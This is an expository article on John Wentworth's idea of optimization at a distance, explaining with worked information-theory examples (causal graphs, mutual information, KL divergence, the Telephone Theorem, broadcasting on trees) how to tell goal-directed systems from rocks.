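# Optimization at a Distance: How Systems Steer Faraway Outcomes Through Information Channels

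## Background: causal graphs, channels and bits of optimization

Optimization at a distance means steering an outcome that is far away, in space or time, from the system steering it. Planning a party three weeks ahead is an everyday example. The planner sends a dozen messages and places an order with a caterer. The messages pass through phone networks into other people's calendars, the order passes through a kitchen the planner has never seen, and on the day buses have to run and babysitters have to turn up. The planner handles almost none of this directly, yet the guests arrive at roughly the right time and there is enough to eat.

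It is not obvious how a few finger movements can have such a result. The room could have been in an enormous number of states that Saturday, most of them without a party, and many disturbances far larger than a keystroke occurred in the weeks between. Nearly all the physical details of the Sunday evening, such as the warmth of the planner's hand on the phone, leave no usable trace three weeks later, but the date and address are preserved. An account of distant steering has to explain why some effects of an action persist while others vanish, and how much control the persistent effects allow.

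The party example comes from John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher. Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2022), proposed in *Optimization at a Distance* that steering faraway things distinguishes interesting optimizers from rocks, which one can always describe as "optimizing" whatever they happen to do. An optimizer here is the part of the world whose outputs push some variable (or group of variables) toward particular values, and the target is that variable or group. In the party example, the planner is the optimizer and the state of the room on Saturday is the target.

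### Optimizing systems

Alex Flint had offered a different definition in 2020, which describes the whole system without a separate optimizer. He defined an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set of starting points, called the basin of attraction, and that keeps doing so when something disturbs it along the way. One of his examples is a computer that finds the square root of two by making a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce an error. If someone overwrites the guess while the program runs, the program still arrives at the square root of two. Similarly, a team of builders with a blueprint will rebuild a wall that an intruder knocks down. Flint treated this robustness as a matter of degree. A ball in a valley counts only weakly, because it recovers from a push but not from a barrier across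 the slope. Billiard balls do not count, because although they always come to rest somewhere, moving one in mid-roll changes where they stop.

The party passes this test reasonably well. If the caterer cancels, the planner finds another, and a guest who loses the address asks for it again. But the definition applies to the planner, guests, phones and kitchen as a whole, and it gives no rule for separating the planner from the rest. Flint intended this. A tree grows toward its mature form, and he saw no sense in asking which part of the tree does the optimizing and which part undergoes it. He did note that some systems, such as a robot moving a vase, split into an engine and an object much more cleanly than others. But he did not ask how far apart the engine and the object are. The square-root program adjusts a number in its own memory, while the planner affects a room across town in three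 weeks' time, yet both are optimizing systems in the same sense. Distinguishing them requires a map of what influences what, and a unit for how much of the influence arrives.

### A map of influence

The map is a causal graph: a diagram of variables with arrows running from causes to effects, in which no chain of arrows leads back to its own start. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends only on its direct causes. In the simplest graph of the party, an arrow runs from the planner's message to the guest's calendar, and another from the calendar to the guest's arrival. To get the probability of any complete history, one multiplies the probabilities along the way:

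P(message, calendar, arrival) = P(message) × P(calendar | message) × P(arrival | calendar)

where the bar means "given". A realistic graph would have vastly more variables, down to individual molecules if one liked, but it would work by the same rule.

A Cartesian boundary is a line through the graph that separates an agent from its environment. Arrows that cross it outward are the agent's actions, and arrows that cross it inward are the agent's observations. If the line is at the planner's skin, keystrokes are actions and light from the screen is an observation. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth described the boundary as artificial, with no fundamental barrier in the physical world that corresponds to it. Every collision between a hair and an air molecule also crosses a line at the skin, and people readily redraw the line when they drive a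 car. Wentworth's proposal set out to remove both of these difficulties, along with the problem of the rock.

A layer, known in graphical models as a Markov blanket, is a set of variables through which all influence from one side of the graph to the other must pass. Someone who knows the exact state of a layer learns nothing more about one side by observing the other. The complete state of the world at noon is a layer, because the past can affect the future only through the present. The walls of a closed box, together with the state of the box when someone shuts it and when someone opens it, also form a layer. The states of the world at noon on Monday, noon on Tuesday and so on up to the party form a series of layers, each of which depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. This turns a tangled graph into a chain, which is far easier to reason about.

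### Channels and what they carry

Each step in such a chain is a channel, meaning a rule that gives the probability of every output for every input. A guest who copies the day of the party from a message into a calendar is a channel. If the day in the message is Saturday, the guest writes Saturday with probability 0.9, say, and Sunday with probability 0.1. A channel doesn't need a wire or a sender who means to communicate, so air carrying heat away from a toaster is also a channel.

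Claude Shannon worked out in the 1940s how to measure what a channel carries. His unit is the bit, which Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, explain as a halving: whoever rules out half of the probability has gained exactly one bit. Learning that an outcome of probability p has occurred is therefore worth log₂(1/p) bits. Entropy is the average of this quantity over all the outcomes of a variable,

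H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)),

and it measures how uncertain the variable is before anyone looks. A marble from an urn with four equally common colours has an entropy of 2 bits. If the colours have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy drops to 1.75 bits, because a guess at the commonest colour is now right half the time. The same figure is the average number of yes-or-no questions that a good guesser would need. Only the probabilities enter the formula; what the outcomes are about makes no difference.

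Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) defines it as the reduction in uncertainty,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and X tells as much about Y as Y tells about X. Pinkard and Waller's example is a black-and-white photograph of an object that may have any of four equally likely colours. The photograph shows only the object's shape. If every shape comes in a single colour of its own, the shape reveals both bits of the colour. If each shape comes in two colours equally often, it reveals one bit, and if every shape comes equally often in every colour it reveals nothing.

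Suppose the planner in the calendar example was equally likely to choose Saturday or Sunday, so the choice has an entropy of one bit. If the guest writes down the wrong day one time in ten, the calendar holds about 0.53 bits of information about the choice, a loss of almost half. A guest who wrote down the wrong day every time would preserve the full bit, since anyone who knew of the habit could reverse it. Mutual information therefore measures how well one variable predicts another, not whether a message arrives unchanged. This matters for steering because an optimizer that knows how its signals get distorted can allow for the distortion in advance, but can do nothing about pure noise.

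The capacity of this channel is also 0.53 bits. Capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of input probabilities can achieve. If a channel affects both inputs in the same way, as this one does, equal probabilities achieve that maximum. If the optimizer always said Saturday, the mutual information would be zero because the input would already be known.

### The data-processing inequality

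Now let the guest's partner copy the day from the guest's calendar, with the same error rate. The partner's entry is correct if both copyists were right or if both were wrong, which happens 82 percent of the time, and the information about the planner's choice falls from 0.53 bits to about 0.32. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that a further channel can never make this number go up. For a chain X → Y → Z, *Towards a Framework for Observational Causality From Time Series* (2019) gives it in the form

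I(X;Z) ≤ min[I(X;Y), I(Y;Z)].

Clever processing does not get around it, and neither does random processing.

The theorem applies only when X reaches Z *solely* through Y, which is why the definition of a layer is so strict. If the planner also phones the partner, the guest's calendar is no longer a layer, and the partner may well know more about the day than the calendar shows. The inequality also allows the two amounts of information to be equal. A partner who copies without error loses nothing, and a chain of perfect copyists could carry the day of the party over any number of steps. The theorem therefore rules out gains along the chain but does not fix the rate of loss, which depends on the particular channels.

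### Counting bits of optimization

Mutual information relates two variables to each other. To measure steering one needs a comparison of a different kind, between the way a single variable behaves with the optimizer and the way it would behave without it. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) provides this. It measures in bits how far a distribution P departs from a distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)).

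The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Swapping the distributions can change its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If P is a coin that always lands heads and Q is a fair coin, D(P‖Q) is 1 bit, but D(Q‖P) is infinite because tails is possible under Q and impossible under P.

Wentworth illustrated this measure with a marble in a box that has 16 slots. The marble is equally likely to be in any of them. Someone turns the box on its side, shakes it and sets it down, so that the marble ends up in one of the 4 slots on the lower side, again with equal probability. Going from 16 possibilities to 4 halves the number twice, so the person has performed two bits of optimization.

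The formula gives the same answer. The distribution without the shaking, called the reference distribution, assigns 1/16 to each slot. The actual distribution assigns 1/4 to each of the four lower slots and zero to the rest, and empty slots contribute nothing to the sum. Hence

D = 4 × (1/4) × log₂((1/4)/(1/16)) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

Subtracting the entropy after optimization (2 bits) from the entropy before it (4 bits) also gives 2 bits, though this shortcut works only when the reference distribution is uniform. An older measure, due to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is based on the probability that an outcome at least this good would arise by chance. It also gives 2 bits here, because a marble left to chance is in the lower four slots with probability 1/4, and log₂ 4 = 2.

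Counting halvings works only when the optimizer succeeds completely, and KL divergence has no such restriction. Suppose that the shaking is careless and the marble reaches the lower slots only 90 percent of the time, while the remaining 10 percent spreads evenly over the other twelve. The divergence is then

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.75) ≈ 1.37 bits.

A failure rate of one in ten costs nearly a third of the optimization.

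Any such figure depends on the baseline. If the box would have come to rest on that side anyway, with the marble in the lower slots, the actual distribution equals the reference distribution and the person who shook the box has contributed zero bits, even though the marble ends up in the same place as in the first version of the story. The baseline is easy to agree on for a marble in a box but harder for a party, because someone has to decide what the planner's friends would have done that Saturday without an invitation.

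### Origin of the idea

Around 2020, Adam Shimi, another researcher interested in agency, suggested to Wentworth that optimization "far away" might be important. Wentworth at first argued against the idea. In 2021 he published *The Telephone Theorem*, about the information that remains after passing through many layers, and named it after the children's game of whispered messages. He combined the two ideas in *Optimization at a Distance* on 16 May 2022, and later that month published a proof that bits of optimization can only be lost in transmission.

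## What it means to optimize something far away

Wentworth's May 2022 post begins with the usual model, in which a Cartesian boundary separates an agent from its environment. Wentworth saw three problems with it.

He also raised two of these in the AXRP interview. One is that molecular collisions cross the boundary, though nobody would call them actions or observations, except perhaps in bulk, as warmth or pressure. The other is that drivers extend the boundary to include the car. People also shrink it when they lose a limb and stop counting it as part of themselves.

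The third problem, the rock, is more fundamental because it calls into question what "optimizer" means. Anyone can draw a boundary around a rock, label whatever crosses it as actions and observations, and say that the rock is optimizing for exactly the actions it takes, with perfect success. The same argument works for everything else. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives the general version. For any history of behaviour, there is a utility function (a numerical score for how good each possibility is) that rates that history above all others. If this is enough to make something an optimizer, then everything is an optimizer.

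### Distance as intervening layers

Wentworth's solution is to count only the optimization of things far from the optimizer. Two parts of a causal graph are far apart if many layers lie between them. The rock then no longer counts as an optimizer, because its supposed target is its own output, with no layers in between. He addresses the other two problems by redefining actions and observations as the information that gets through the layers in between, so stray collisions and the exact position of the boundary matter much less.

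One commenter, Bird Concept, thought the rock failed as an optimizer for a simpler reason. A person in a messy room may well tidy it, and a child left with a bowl of sweets will eat them. Both changes would be very unlikely otherwise. A rock in the corner barely affects what is likely to happen to the room. Wentworth replied that this was the same intuition, because the person changes something other than themselves.

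Layers can be snapshots of the world at successive moments, so a target may be far away in time but not in space. Wentworth's example is a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A chess program that receives its reward at the end of the game has to choose its opening dozens of moves earlier, and every position and reply by the opponent lies in between. On Wentworth's account this makes the reward a distant target, even though it may be just a number in the same computer. He said the same of a bacterium swimming toward food, whose target is its own future state.

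Wentworth didn't say how many layers count as "many", and it is hard to see how he could have, since, as he noted, there are usually many ways to draw the layers between the same two things. A party three weeks after the planner's message is about twenty layers away if the snapshots are daily and about five hundred if they are hourly, though the party is no further off. The number of layers therefore can't measure distance by itself. The definition is useful only if the optimizer's influence changes as it passes through the layers.

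### The dynamic-programming objection

When Shimi first suggested that distance might matter, Wentworth had an objection ready, based on dynamic programming, a method of solving a long problem by working backwards from its last step. Let X be the distant target and u(X) the utility that the agent assigns to each of its values. Each state of the layer just before X makes some values of X more likely than others, so one can give that state a utility of its own, namely the average of u(X) that follows from it. Repeating this for each earlier layer leads back to the agent's actions:

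u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)].

E is the average, and do(A) means that someone sets the action to A rather than just learning that A occurred. An agent that maximizes u′ over its own actions behaves the same way as one that maximizes u over the distant target.

In the calendar example, suppose the planner assigns a utility of 1 to the guest's partner having Saturday written down and 0 to Sunday. If one copy in ten is wrong, "Saturday" in the guest's calendar has an expected utility of 0.9 and "Sunday" has 0.1. Sending "Saturday" has an expected utility of 0.82, the chance that the partner ends up with Saturday written down, and sending "Sunday" has 0.18. A second planner, who doesn't care about anyone's calendar, might just like typing "Saturday" and assign utilities of 0.82 and 0.18 to the two messages. Both planners send the same message. If every distant goal can be matched this way by a goal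 about one's own actions, optimization at a distance seems to be no different from optimizing one's own actions, which is what the rock does.

Wentworth answered that every goal about distant things has a matching goal about actions, but a goal about actions may not match any goal about distant things. Optimizing nearby is a trivial condition that fits "basically any system", including the interesting ones.

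Both parts of this exchange have formal counterparts in later work. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a decision by how much better one can predict it by assuming that it serves some utility function over a target than by guessing at random. In the paper's running example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores one bit, and one that goes to it 80 percent of the time scores about 0.28 bits. The paper proves that if all influence from a decision to a target passes through some layer, the decision is at least as goal-directed toward the layer as toward the target. An agent with a goal for next week will therefore also appear to have a goal for tomorrow, which is another form of the dynamic-programming argument.

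The rock example is also a problem for MacDermott and colleagues' theory. If the utility function can be any function of a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, including the rock's. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goal-directedness toward variables that exclude the actions. This requirement is weaker than Wentworth's, because the target only has to be something other than the action and can be a single step away.

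### Sixteen actions and two outcomes

Wentworth did not work through a case in which the converse fails. The following calculation, which does not come from his post, shows how badly it can fail. Suppose a system has 16 possible actions and the distant outcome X is either 0 or 1. Write P(1|a) for the probability that X = 1 after action a, and assume that this probability differs from one action to the next. Then

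u′(a) = u(0) + (u(1) − u(0)) P(1|a).

The first term is the same for every action, so only the second affects the ranking. If u(1) is larger than u(0), the actions rank in order of P(1|a), and if it is smaller, they rank in the reverse order. If the two are equal, the system is indifferent. Assigning utilities directly to 16 actions can produce any of their 16! orders, or about 21 trillion, but a goal about X can produce only two of them.

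Shimi recalled a similar intuition from the original discussion, that there are more ways to optimize nearby than to optimize one specific thing far away.

An observer can learn how a system ranks its actions only by watching it choose from different sets of them, for instance by blocking some. A system that always takes the same action shows only its top-ranked one, so the test is much weaker. The system passes if that action makes X = 1 more likely, or less likely, than any other action would. Two of the 16 actions meet this condition, so a system whose one action was set at random would still pass one time in eight. A pass by itself is therefore poor evidence of a distant goal.

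Whatever a real rock "does" has almost no effect on distant outcomes, so P(1|a) is nearly the same for every action. In the limit, u′ is flat, all actions are equally good, and the rock is technically optimal for any goal. The definition has to exclude this case explicitly. MacDermott and colleagues' measure does so because it is always zero when the decision has no causal influence on the target.

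The count rises quickly if the distant outcome can take more than two values. With k values, u′(a) is a weighted sum of k − 1 probabilities, plus a constant. Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, had already counted the rankings that such sums can produce. His illustration was an art judge who gives each of n paintings a weighted average of its scores on d attributes. Barring special coincidences among the scores, the number of possible rankings Q(n, d) obeys

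Q(n + 1, d) = Q(n, d) + n Q(n, d − 1),

starting from Q(2, d) = 2 and Q(n, 1) = 2. For 16 actions this allows 240 rankings if the distant outcome has three values and 13,162 if it has four. These are still tiny fractions of 21 trillion. Once the outcome has sixteen values, however, every ranking is possible and the condition excludes none of them.

The restriction therefore arises when there are too few distinguishable outcomes for the number of actions. Distance matters to the extent that it causes this. Suppose X has a million possible values, but actions can affect it only through a layer with two states. Averaging u(X) for each state reduces the problem to the two-outcome case, so again only two rankings are possible. Noise alone doesn't have this effect. In the calendar example, copying errors reduced the gap between the two messages from 1 to 0.64 but didn't change their order.

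Cover also showed that some items can never come first or last, whatever the weights. For example, suppose a system has four actions that affect three distant outcomes. Each of the first three actions makes a different outcome 80 percent likely and the other two 10 percent likely each, while the fourth makes all three outcomes equally likely. The fourth action's expected utility is the average of the other three, so it cannot be higher than all of them. A system that always takes the fourth action when the others are available is not optimizing any of these outcomes, unless it is indifferent among them.

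### The missing proof

Wentworth acknowledged in the 2022 post that he had only dismissed an objection and had not shown that some systems optimize at a distance while others do not. He promised to show this in one of several posts over the following weeks. None of the later titles in his series, *Basic Foundations for Agent Models*, matches this topic. They refer to lost bits of optimization, the measurement of utility, distributed decisions and general-purpose search.

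A result of the promised kind appeared about two years later, under a different heading. Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (April 2024) is about when a system's choices are consistent enough for a single goal to explain them. In one example, a system trades a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. If the system cares only about which food it ends up with, these swaps make sense only if it values all three foods equally. But a utility function that rewards each swap as it happens can easily explain them.

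Wentworth and David Lorell turned this into a theorem in August 2024, in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. Their system runs for a fixed number of steps. At each step, the current state and the action taken determine the next state. Only the final state has value. They proved that some policies are not optimal for any assignment of values to final states, except the trivial one that makes all final states equally good.

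The simplest example of a policy that serves no distant goal is staying put in a world where the system could move from any state to any other in one step. If the system starts in state S, it could finish anywhere but finishes in S, so S must be at least as good as every other state. The same holds for every starting state, so all states must be equally good. The general proof extends this reasoning to cases where two states both offer a choice between A and B, and the policy picks A in one and B in the other. Any goal that makes both choices optimal must value the final states that A and B lead to equally. The policy serves no distant goal exactly when such equalities link all the final states together.

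This is a fair reconstruction of the rock, except that it always stays where someone puts it even though, unlike a rock, it could go anywhere. It also proves that distance matters. Wentworth and Lorell pointed out that if rewards can arrive at intermediate steps, every policy is optimal for some set of rewards, because the reward for whatever the policy does at each step can be made large enough to outweigh everything that comes later.

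The theorem assumes that nothing happens by chance and that the system always knows the complete state of the world. Wentworth and Lorell expected it to extend easily to policies that are only approximately optimal, but wrote that uncertainty about the current state "completely destroys the proof". The party planner is uncertain about nearly everything, from the caterer's reliability to the guests' other plans, so the claim remains plausible but unproved for such cases. The 16-action calculation does allow for chance, but it covers only a single decision.

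Commenters on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* also found exceptions. One pointed out that if the system always starts in the same place and no two paths ever meet, there is only one way to reach each final state, so any path is the best way to get where it goes. Another described a system that picks prize room A if it comes in by the front door and prize room B if it comes in by the side door, although both rooms are open to it either way. This behavior fits only if the system values the two rooms equally. But if the final state includes a record of which door the system used, "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" become separate outcomes, and their separate values can explain the choice. In these exceptions, as in the case of sixteen outcomes for sixteen actions, the distant outcome is described in so much detail that it records what the system did, so requiring the outcome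 to be distant rules out no behavior.

A longer dispute in the same thread concerned who gets to choose the target. A commenter argued that the theorem is only interesting if it is limited to resources that humans care about. Wentworth disagreed, saying that it needs only a notion of space and time. The commenter replied that, for any system, one can look up its actual long-range effects and choose a description of the world that makes those effects look specially favoured. This seems right, so the test is informative only if the observer chooses X before looking at what the system does to it. MacDermott and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own measure. Its value can change if one replaces a yes-or-no target with a finer one, and it may be misleadingly low if nobody thought to measure the right variable. They treat a score as evidence of goal-directedness and warn that a low one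 does not prove its absence.

### Robustness, competence and feedback

Another commenter, aysja, suggested connecting the rock to the world through a person who watches its internal state and presses various buttons accordingly. The rock then affects distant variables, but the person is clearly the optimizer, and a boundary around either of them alone seems wrong. Wentworth replied that he had offered only necessary conditions and did not claim to say which boundaries are natural. He added that the post had left out another necessary condition, that the optimization be robust to changes in the environment, and that the rock looks like a non-optimizer because it lacks this robustness.

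That is a large omission, because Flint had built his definition on robustness. A system can have either reach or robustness without the other. A long row of dominoes transmits the first push to the far end of the hall, but removing one domino stops the effect. Flint's square-root program recovers from interference, but its target is a number in its own memory. The party planner has both reach and robustness.

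Shimi's main criticism was that an incompetent agent can look like no agent at all to someone who doesn't know how it works inside. He thought telling a rock from a human was much easier than deciding whether something that behaves like a chimpanzee, and about which we have very little data, is an agent pursuing a dangerous goal. In the 16-action example, a system that aims for X = 1 but misjudges which action is best will usually choose one of the 14 actions that fail.

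A graded measure helps somewhat. MacDermott and colleagues compare a policy with models at every level of skill, so an agent can score above zero without being optimal. They tested this in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal square without stepping onto a cliff. When they replaced between 10 and 90 percent of a good policy's choices with random ones, its score fell toward zero as the randomness increased. An agent that pursues a distant goal badly enough will therefore score about the same as a system with no goal.

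Wentworth also described influence as running one way. He compared an optimizer to a phased array, a set of small antennas whose waves add up to a single beam. The commenter tailcalled objected that this picture leaves out long paths that run from the agent to the environment, back to the agent and out again, which tailcalled considered one of the harder parts of agency. Wentworth agreed that two-way interaction was the right way to set up models of agents, and said the picture generalizes easily to a combined transmitter and receiver.

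A causal graph can represent a feedback loop as a chain of dated events. The planner's order on Monday leads to the caterer's cancellation on Wednesday, which leads to another phone call on Thursday and food on Saturday. But the planner also acts in the layers between the order and the party. The value of Monday's order depends on what the planner would do on Thursday, so the A in u′(A) has to stand for a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. With sixteen possible actions and two possible replies from the caterer, there are 16² = 256 such rules.

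## What information survives a long chain of layers

In the calendar example, each copy with a 10 percent error rate loses some information about which day the planner chose, and after ten copies less than 0.01 bits of the original bit remain. A printed calendar on a wall also forms a chain of layers, one for each moment it hangs there, but it still shows the same date after millions of layers. Wentworth's Telephone Theorem concerns this difference.

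The theorem applies to any chain of layers M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …, where M₀ is the original message, whether or not anyone sent it on purpose. The aim is to determine how much information Mₙ can still contain about M₀ when n is very large.

### Why the losses run out

By the data-processing inequality, the mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) never rises as n grows. It also cannot fall below zero, so if it starts out finite, it must approach some limit. Once it is close to that limit, each later step must conserve the remaining information almost perfectly.

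The losses across all steps cannot total more than the message's entropy, H(M₀), so at most H(M₀)/ε steps can lose ε bits or more. A choice between two days carries at most one bit, so at most 100 steps can lose a hundredth of a bit or more, however long the chain is.

Wentworth concluded that long-range information is "roughly binary", meaning that a chain eventually either conserves it or loses it. Partial information can still survive if the errors come early. If the guest copies the day with a 10 percent error rate and everyone after that copies perfectly, the 0.53 bits that the guest preserved will last forever. But if every copyist loses a tenth of the information that arrives, the amount left shrinks toward zero.

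The argument does not fix when the losses happen. A letter can lie in a drawer for a million layers before someone burns it.

### Deterministic constraints

The second half of the theorem describes a step that loses nothing. Wentworth showed that such a step requires a deterministic constraint: a function f of one layer and a function g of the next such that

f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1,

where this shared value contains everything that either layer reveals about M₀. In the children's game, the players might garble every word but always pass on a message of the same length. Length is then a deterministic constraint, and whatever one can infer from the length of the original message survives to the end of the line.

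The two functions can differ because a signal may change form on the way. For example, air some distance from a toaster is cooler than the toaster, but an observer can correct for the difference if it is predictable.

Leon Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* works out the proof for variables with finitely many values. The main idea is to let f and g be posterior distributions. For each possible state m of a layer, f(m) lists the probabilities that someone who sees m should assign to the possible original messages. The proof only needs to consider three layers, M₀ → M₁ → M₂, because M₀, Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ form a chain of the same kind.

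Suppose M₂ contains as much information about M₀ as M₁ does. Since M₂ gets all its information about M₀ from M₁, someone who knows M₂ would then learn nothing more about M₀ by looking at M₁. The variables therefore also form a chain in the order M₀ → M₂ → M₁, which gives two ways to write the same joint probability:

P(m₀ | m₁) P(m₁, m₂) = P(m₀, m₁, m₂) = P(m₀ | m₂) P(m₁, m₂).

Dividing by P(m₁, m₂) wherever it is positive leaves

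P(m₀ | m₁) = P(m₀ | m₂).

So for every pair of states that can occur together, both layers give the same posterior over M₀, which is the constraint f(M₁) = g(M₂). The posterior contains all the surviving information, because someone who knows only the posterior can predict M₀ as well as someone who knows the whole layer. Conversely, if two functions satisfy the constraint and contain all the layers' information about M₀, then the posteriors agree, M₁ adds no information about M₀ once M₂ is known, and the step has lost no information.

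A variant of the calendar example shows what f does. Suppose the guest gets the day right 90 percent of the time and writes it either in full or abbreviated, so there are four possible entries. Each later copyist keeps the day but tosses a coin to decide whether to abbreviate it. The posterior probability of Saturday is 90 percent after "Saturday" or "Sat" and 10 percent after "Sunday" or "Sun", so f merges the four entries into two. The first coin toss erases whether the guest abbreviated the day, but the day the guest wrote survives any number of copies.

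Information theorists had already found a close counterpart for communication networks. In *On Capacity of Line Networks*, Niesen, Fragouli and Tuninetti (2007) showed that if every relay in a long row of identical channels does the same thing, the row's capacity approaches the logarithm of the number of eigenvalues of size one in the table of transition probabilities. An eigenvalue is a factor by which each step multiplies some pattern of probabilities, so any pattern whose factor is smaller than one in size dies out. The copyists who toss coins have two eigenvalues of size one, so log₂ 2 = 1 bit survives. A copyist who always writes the wrong day has eigenvalues 1 and −1, which also preserves one bit, although f then has to reverse the days at every step. With a 10 percent error rate, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.8, so only one has size one and log₂ 1 = 0 bits survive.

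### A box of gas

Wentworth's main physical example is a sealed box of gas, where each layer is a snapshot of all the molecules at one moment. Collisions amplify tiny disturbances, including quantum ones, so the molecules' positions soon carry no information about where they started. But the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay the same from one snapshot to the next. These are deterministic constraints, and they are the only information that long-term predictions about the gas can use. Temperature, density and pressure carry the same information in another form. Wentworth's account implies that physicists had little choice but to use these variables, and that they would have to add any other conserved quantity they discovered.

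In the AXRP interview, Wentworth used billiard balls to show how quickly the other details vanish. Each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty in a ball's direction. Thirty doublings multiply an error by about a billion, enough to turn a nanometre into a metre.

He also described a simpler system whose state is a single number. An observer can read only the first ten binary digits. Those ten digits depend on the first eleven digits one step earlier, on the first twelve digits two steps earlier, and so on. The easiest way to get this behaviour is to shift all the digits one place to the left at each step and drop the first. If the digits are random, a reading after n steps has 10 − n bits in common with the first reading, and after ten steps it has none. The steps themselves involve no randomness, because each new digit the observer reads was in the number from the beginning, beyond the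 tenth place.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked how a deterministic world could lose information. If two different states of the world never lead to the same later state, an exact snapshot of the gas determines its earlier states. The theorem still holds in that case, but the deterministic constraint is the entire microscopic state, so no information is lost. Wentworth replied that different states become indistinguishable when someone observes them, because an eye or a ruler cannot distinguish positions a nanometre apart.

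The gas example therefore requires either real randomness, such as the quantum disturbances in Wentworth's original post, or observers with limited precision. Which one applies makes little difference to the party planner, because nobody can arrange air molecules precisely enough to affect a party three weeks later in a chosen way.

### Copied strings

Exact conservation is rare outside physics, but the theorem has what Wentworth called a "big loophole". A constraint doesn't have to hold exactly at any layer, as long as it gets closer and closer to exact further along the chain. This can happen when there are many copies.

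His example starts with a piece of string. Someone cuts two new pieces to match its length, throws the original away, and repeats the process with each new piece. Each cut adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The variance of any single string's error relative to the original therefore grows with each layer, reaching ns² after n layers.

The average does much better. Let Aₙ be the average length of the 2ⁿ strings at layer n. Every string has two copies, so without errors Aₙ₊₁ would equal Aₙ. The errors shift it by the average of 2ⁿ⁺¹ independent amounts, and the variance of that shift is s²/2ⁿ⁺¹. Adding up the shifts from the first layer to the n-th gives

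s²(1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ) = s²(1 − 2⁻ⁿ).

This never exceeds s², so the strings in any layer, however deep, are together at least as good as one direct measurement of the original string with standard deviation s.

Suppose s is 1 mm. Layer 10 has 1,024 strings, each typically off by about 3.2 mm, but their average is typically off by slightly less than 1 mm. If the original lengths vary normally with a standard deviation of 10 mm, the first layer contains 3.83 bits about the original, and the amount falls toward 3.33 bits in later layers. With only one copy per layer, 1.73 bits would remain after ten layers and about 0.07 after a thousand.

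The average is the deterministic constraint here, but only in the limit. It moves by about 0.02 mm between layers 10 and 11 and by less after that, but two successive averages are never exactly equal. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), the review by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan mentioned above, states the theorem more carefully to account for this. It proves that the posterior after n layers converges in probability, which means that the chance that it differs from its final value by more than any given margin goes to zero. An appendix, *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, warns against the simpler reading that the constraint holds with a probability approaching one. The strings show that the probability of it holding exactly can be zero at every layer.

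### How much redundancy is enough

Copying does not always rescue information. Gu, Roozbehani and Polyanskiy (2020), in *Broadcasting on trees near criticality*, studied the same branching pattern with a single bit in place of a length. Each person who receives the bit passes it on to d others, and each of these links flips it with probability δ. The people in a very distant layer can together guess the original bit better than chance only if δ is below a critical value. *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2018) gives the formula behind it, which for regular trees amounts to

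d(1 − 2δ)² > 1.

A rough calculation shows where this threshold comes from. If we write the two days as +1 and −1, each link multiplies the average value of a copy by 1 − 2δ. After n links, the sum of all dⁿ copies therefore averages dⁿ(1 − 2δ)ⁿ times the original value. Random errors make that sum fluctuate by at least about √(dⁿ), so the average outgrows the fluctuations only if d(1 − 2δ)² is greater than one. Copied strings have no such threshold because their errors add to the length without shrinking the signal.

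With two copies each and a 10 percent error rate, the left side is 2 × 0.64 = 1.28, so the day of the party survives any number of layers. With a 20 percent error rate, it is 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, and the day is eventually lost even though the number of calendars grows exponentially. Three copies each would raise it to 1.08, and the day would survive again.

The rough argument considers only the sum of the copies, but an observer might also use their positions in the tree. Proving that the positions don't help below the threshold was the hard part. According to *Accuracy-Memory Tradeoffs and Phase Transitions in Belief Propagation* (2019), Kesten and Stigum showed in 1966 that the bit survives above the threshold, but the proof that it vanishes below the threshold appeared only in 1995 for regular trees, and later for general ones.

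Wentworth suspected that constraints that hold only in the limit always involve an average over independent errors, as with the strings. A recent result makes this doubtful. In *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* (2026), the message is a label from an ever larger set, each node passes it to d others, and each link copies it faithfully with probability λ. The label can then survive whenever dλ > 1, a weaker condition than dλ² > 1, the equivalent of the threshold above. For example, if d = 2 and λ = 0.6, then dλ is 1.2 and dλ² is 0.72, so only the weaker condition holds. The label can survive because an unbroken line of perfect copies has a positive chance of going on forever. With so many possible labels, two distant branches would hardly ever end up with the same one by accident, so a match between them is evidence of a common source. Recovering the label therefore seems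 to rely more on matching than on averaging.

Both kinds of tree need a billion strings for thirty rounds of doubling. Correcting errors along the way takes far fewer resources. Suppose each copyist writes the day 15 times, getting each entry wrong 10 percent of the time, and the next copyist takes the majority and writes that 15 times. The majority is wrong about once in 30,000 steps, so the day will probably survive a thousand copyists. With 25 entries, the majority is wrong about once in six million steps, so the day will probably survive 200,000 copyists, 200 times as many.

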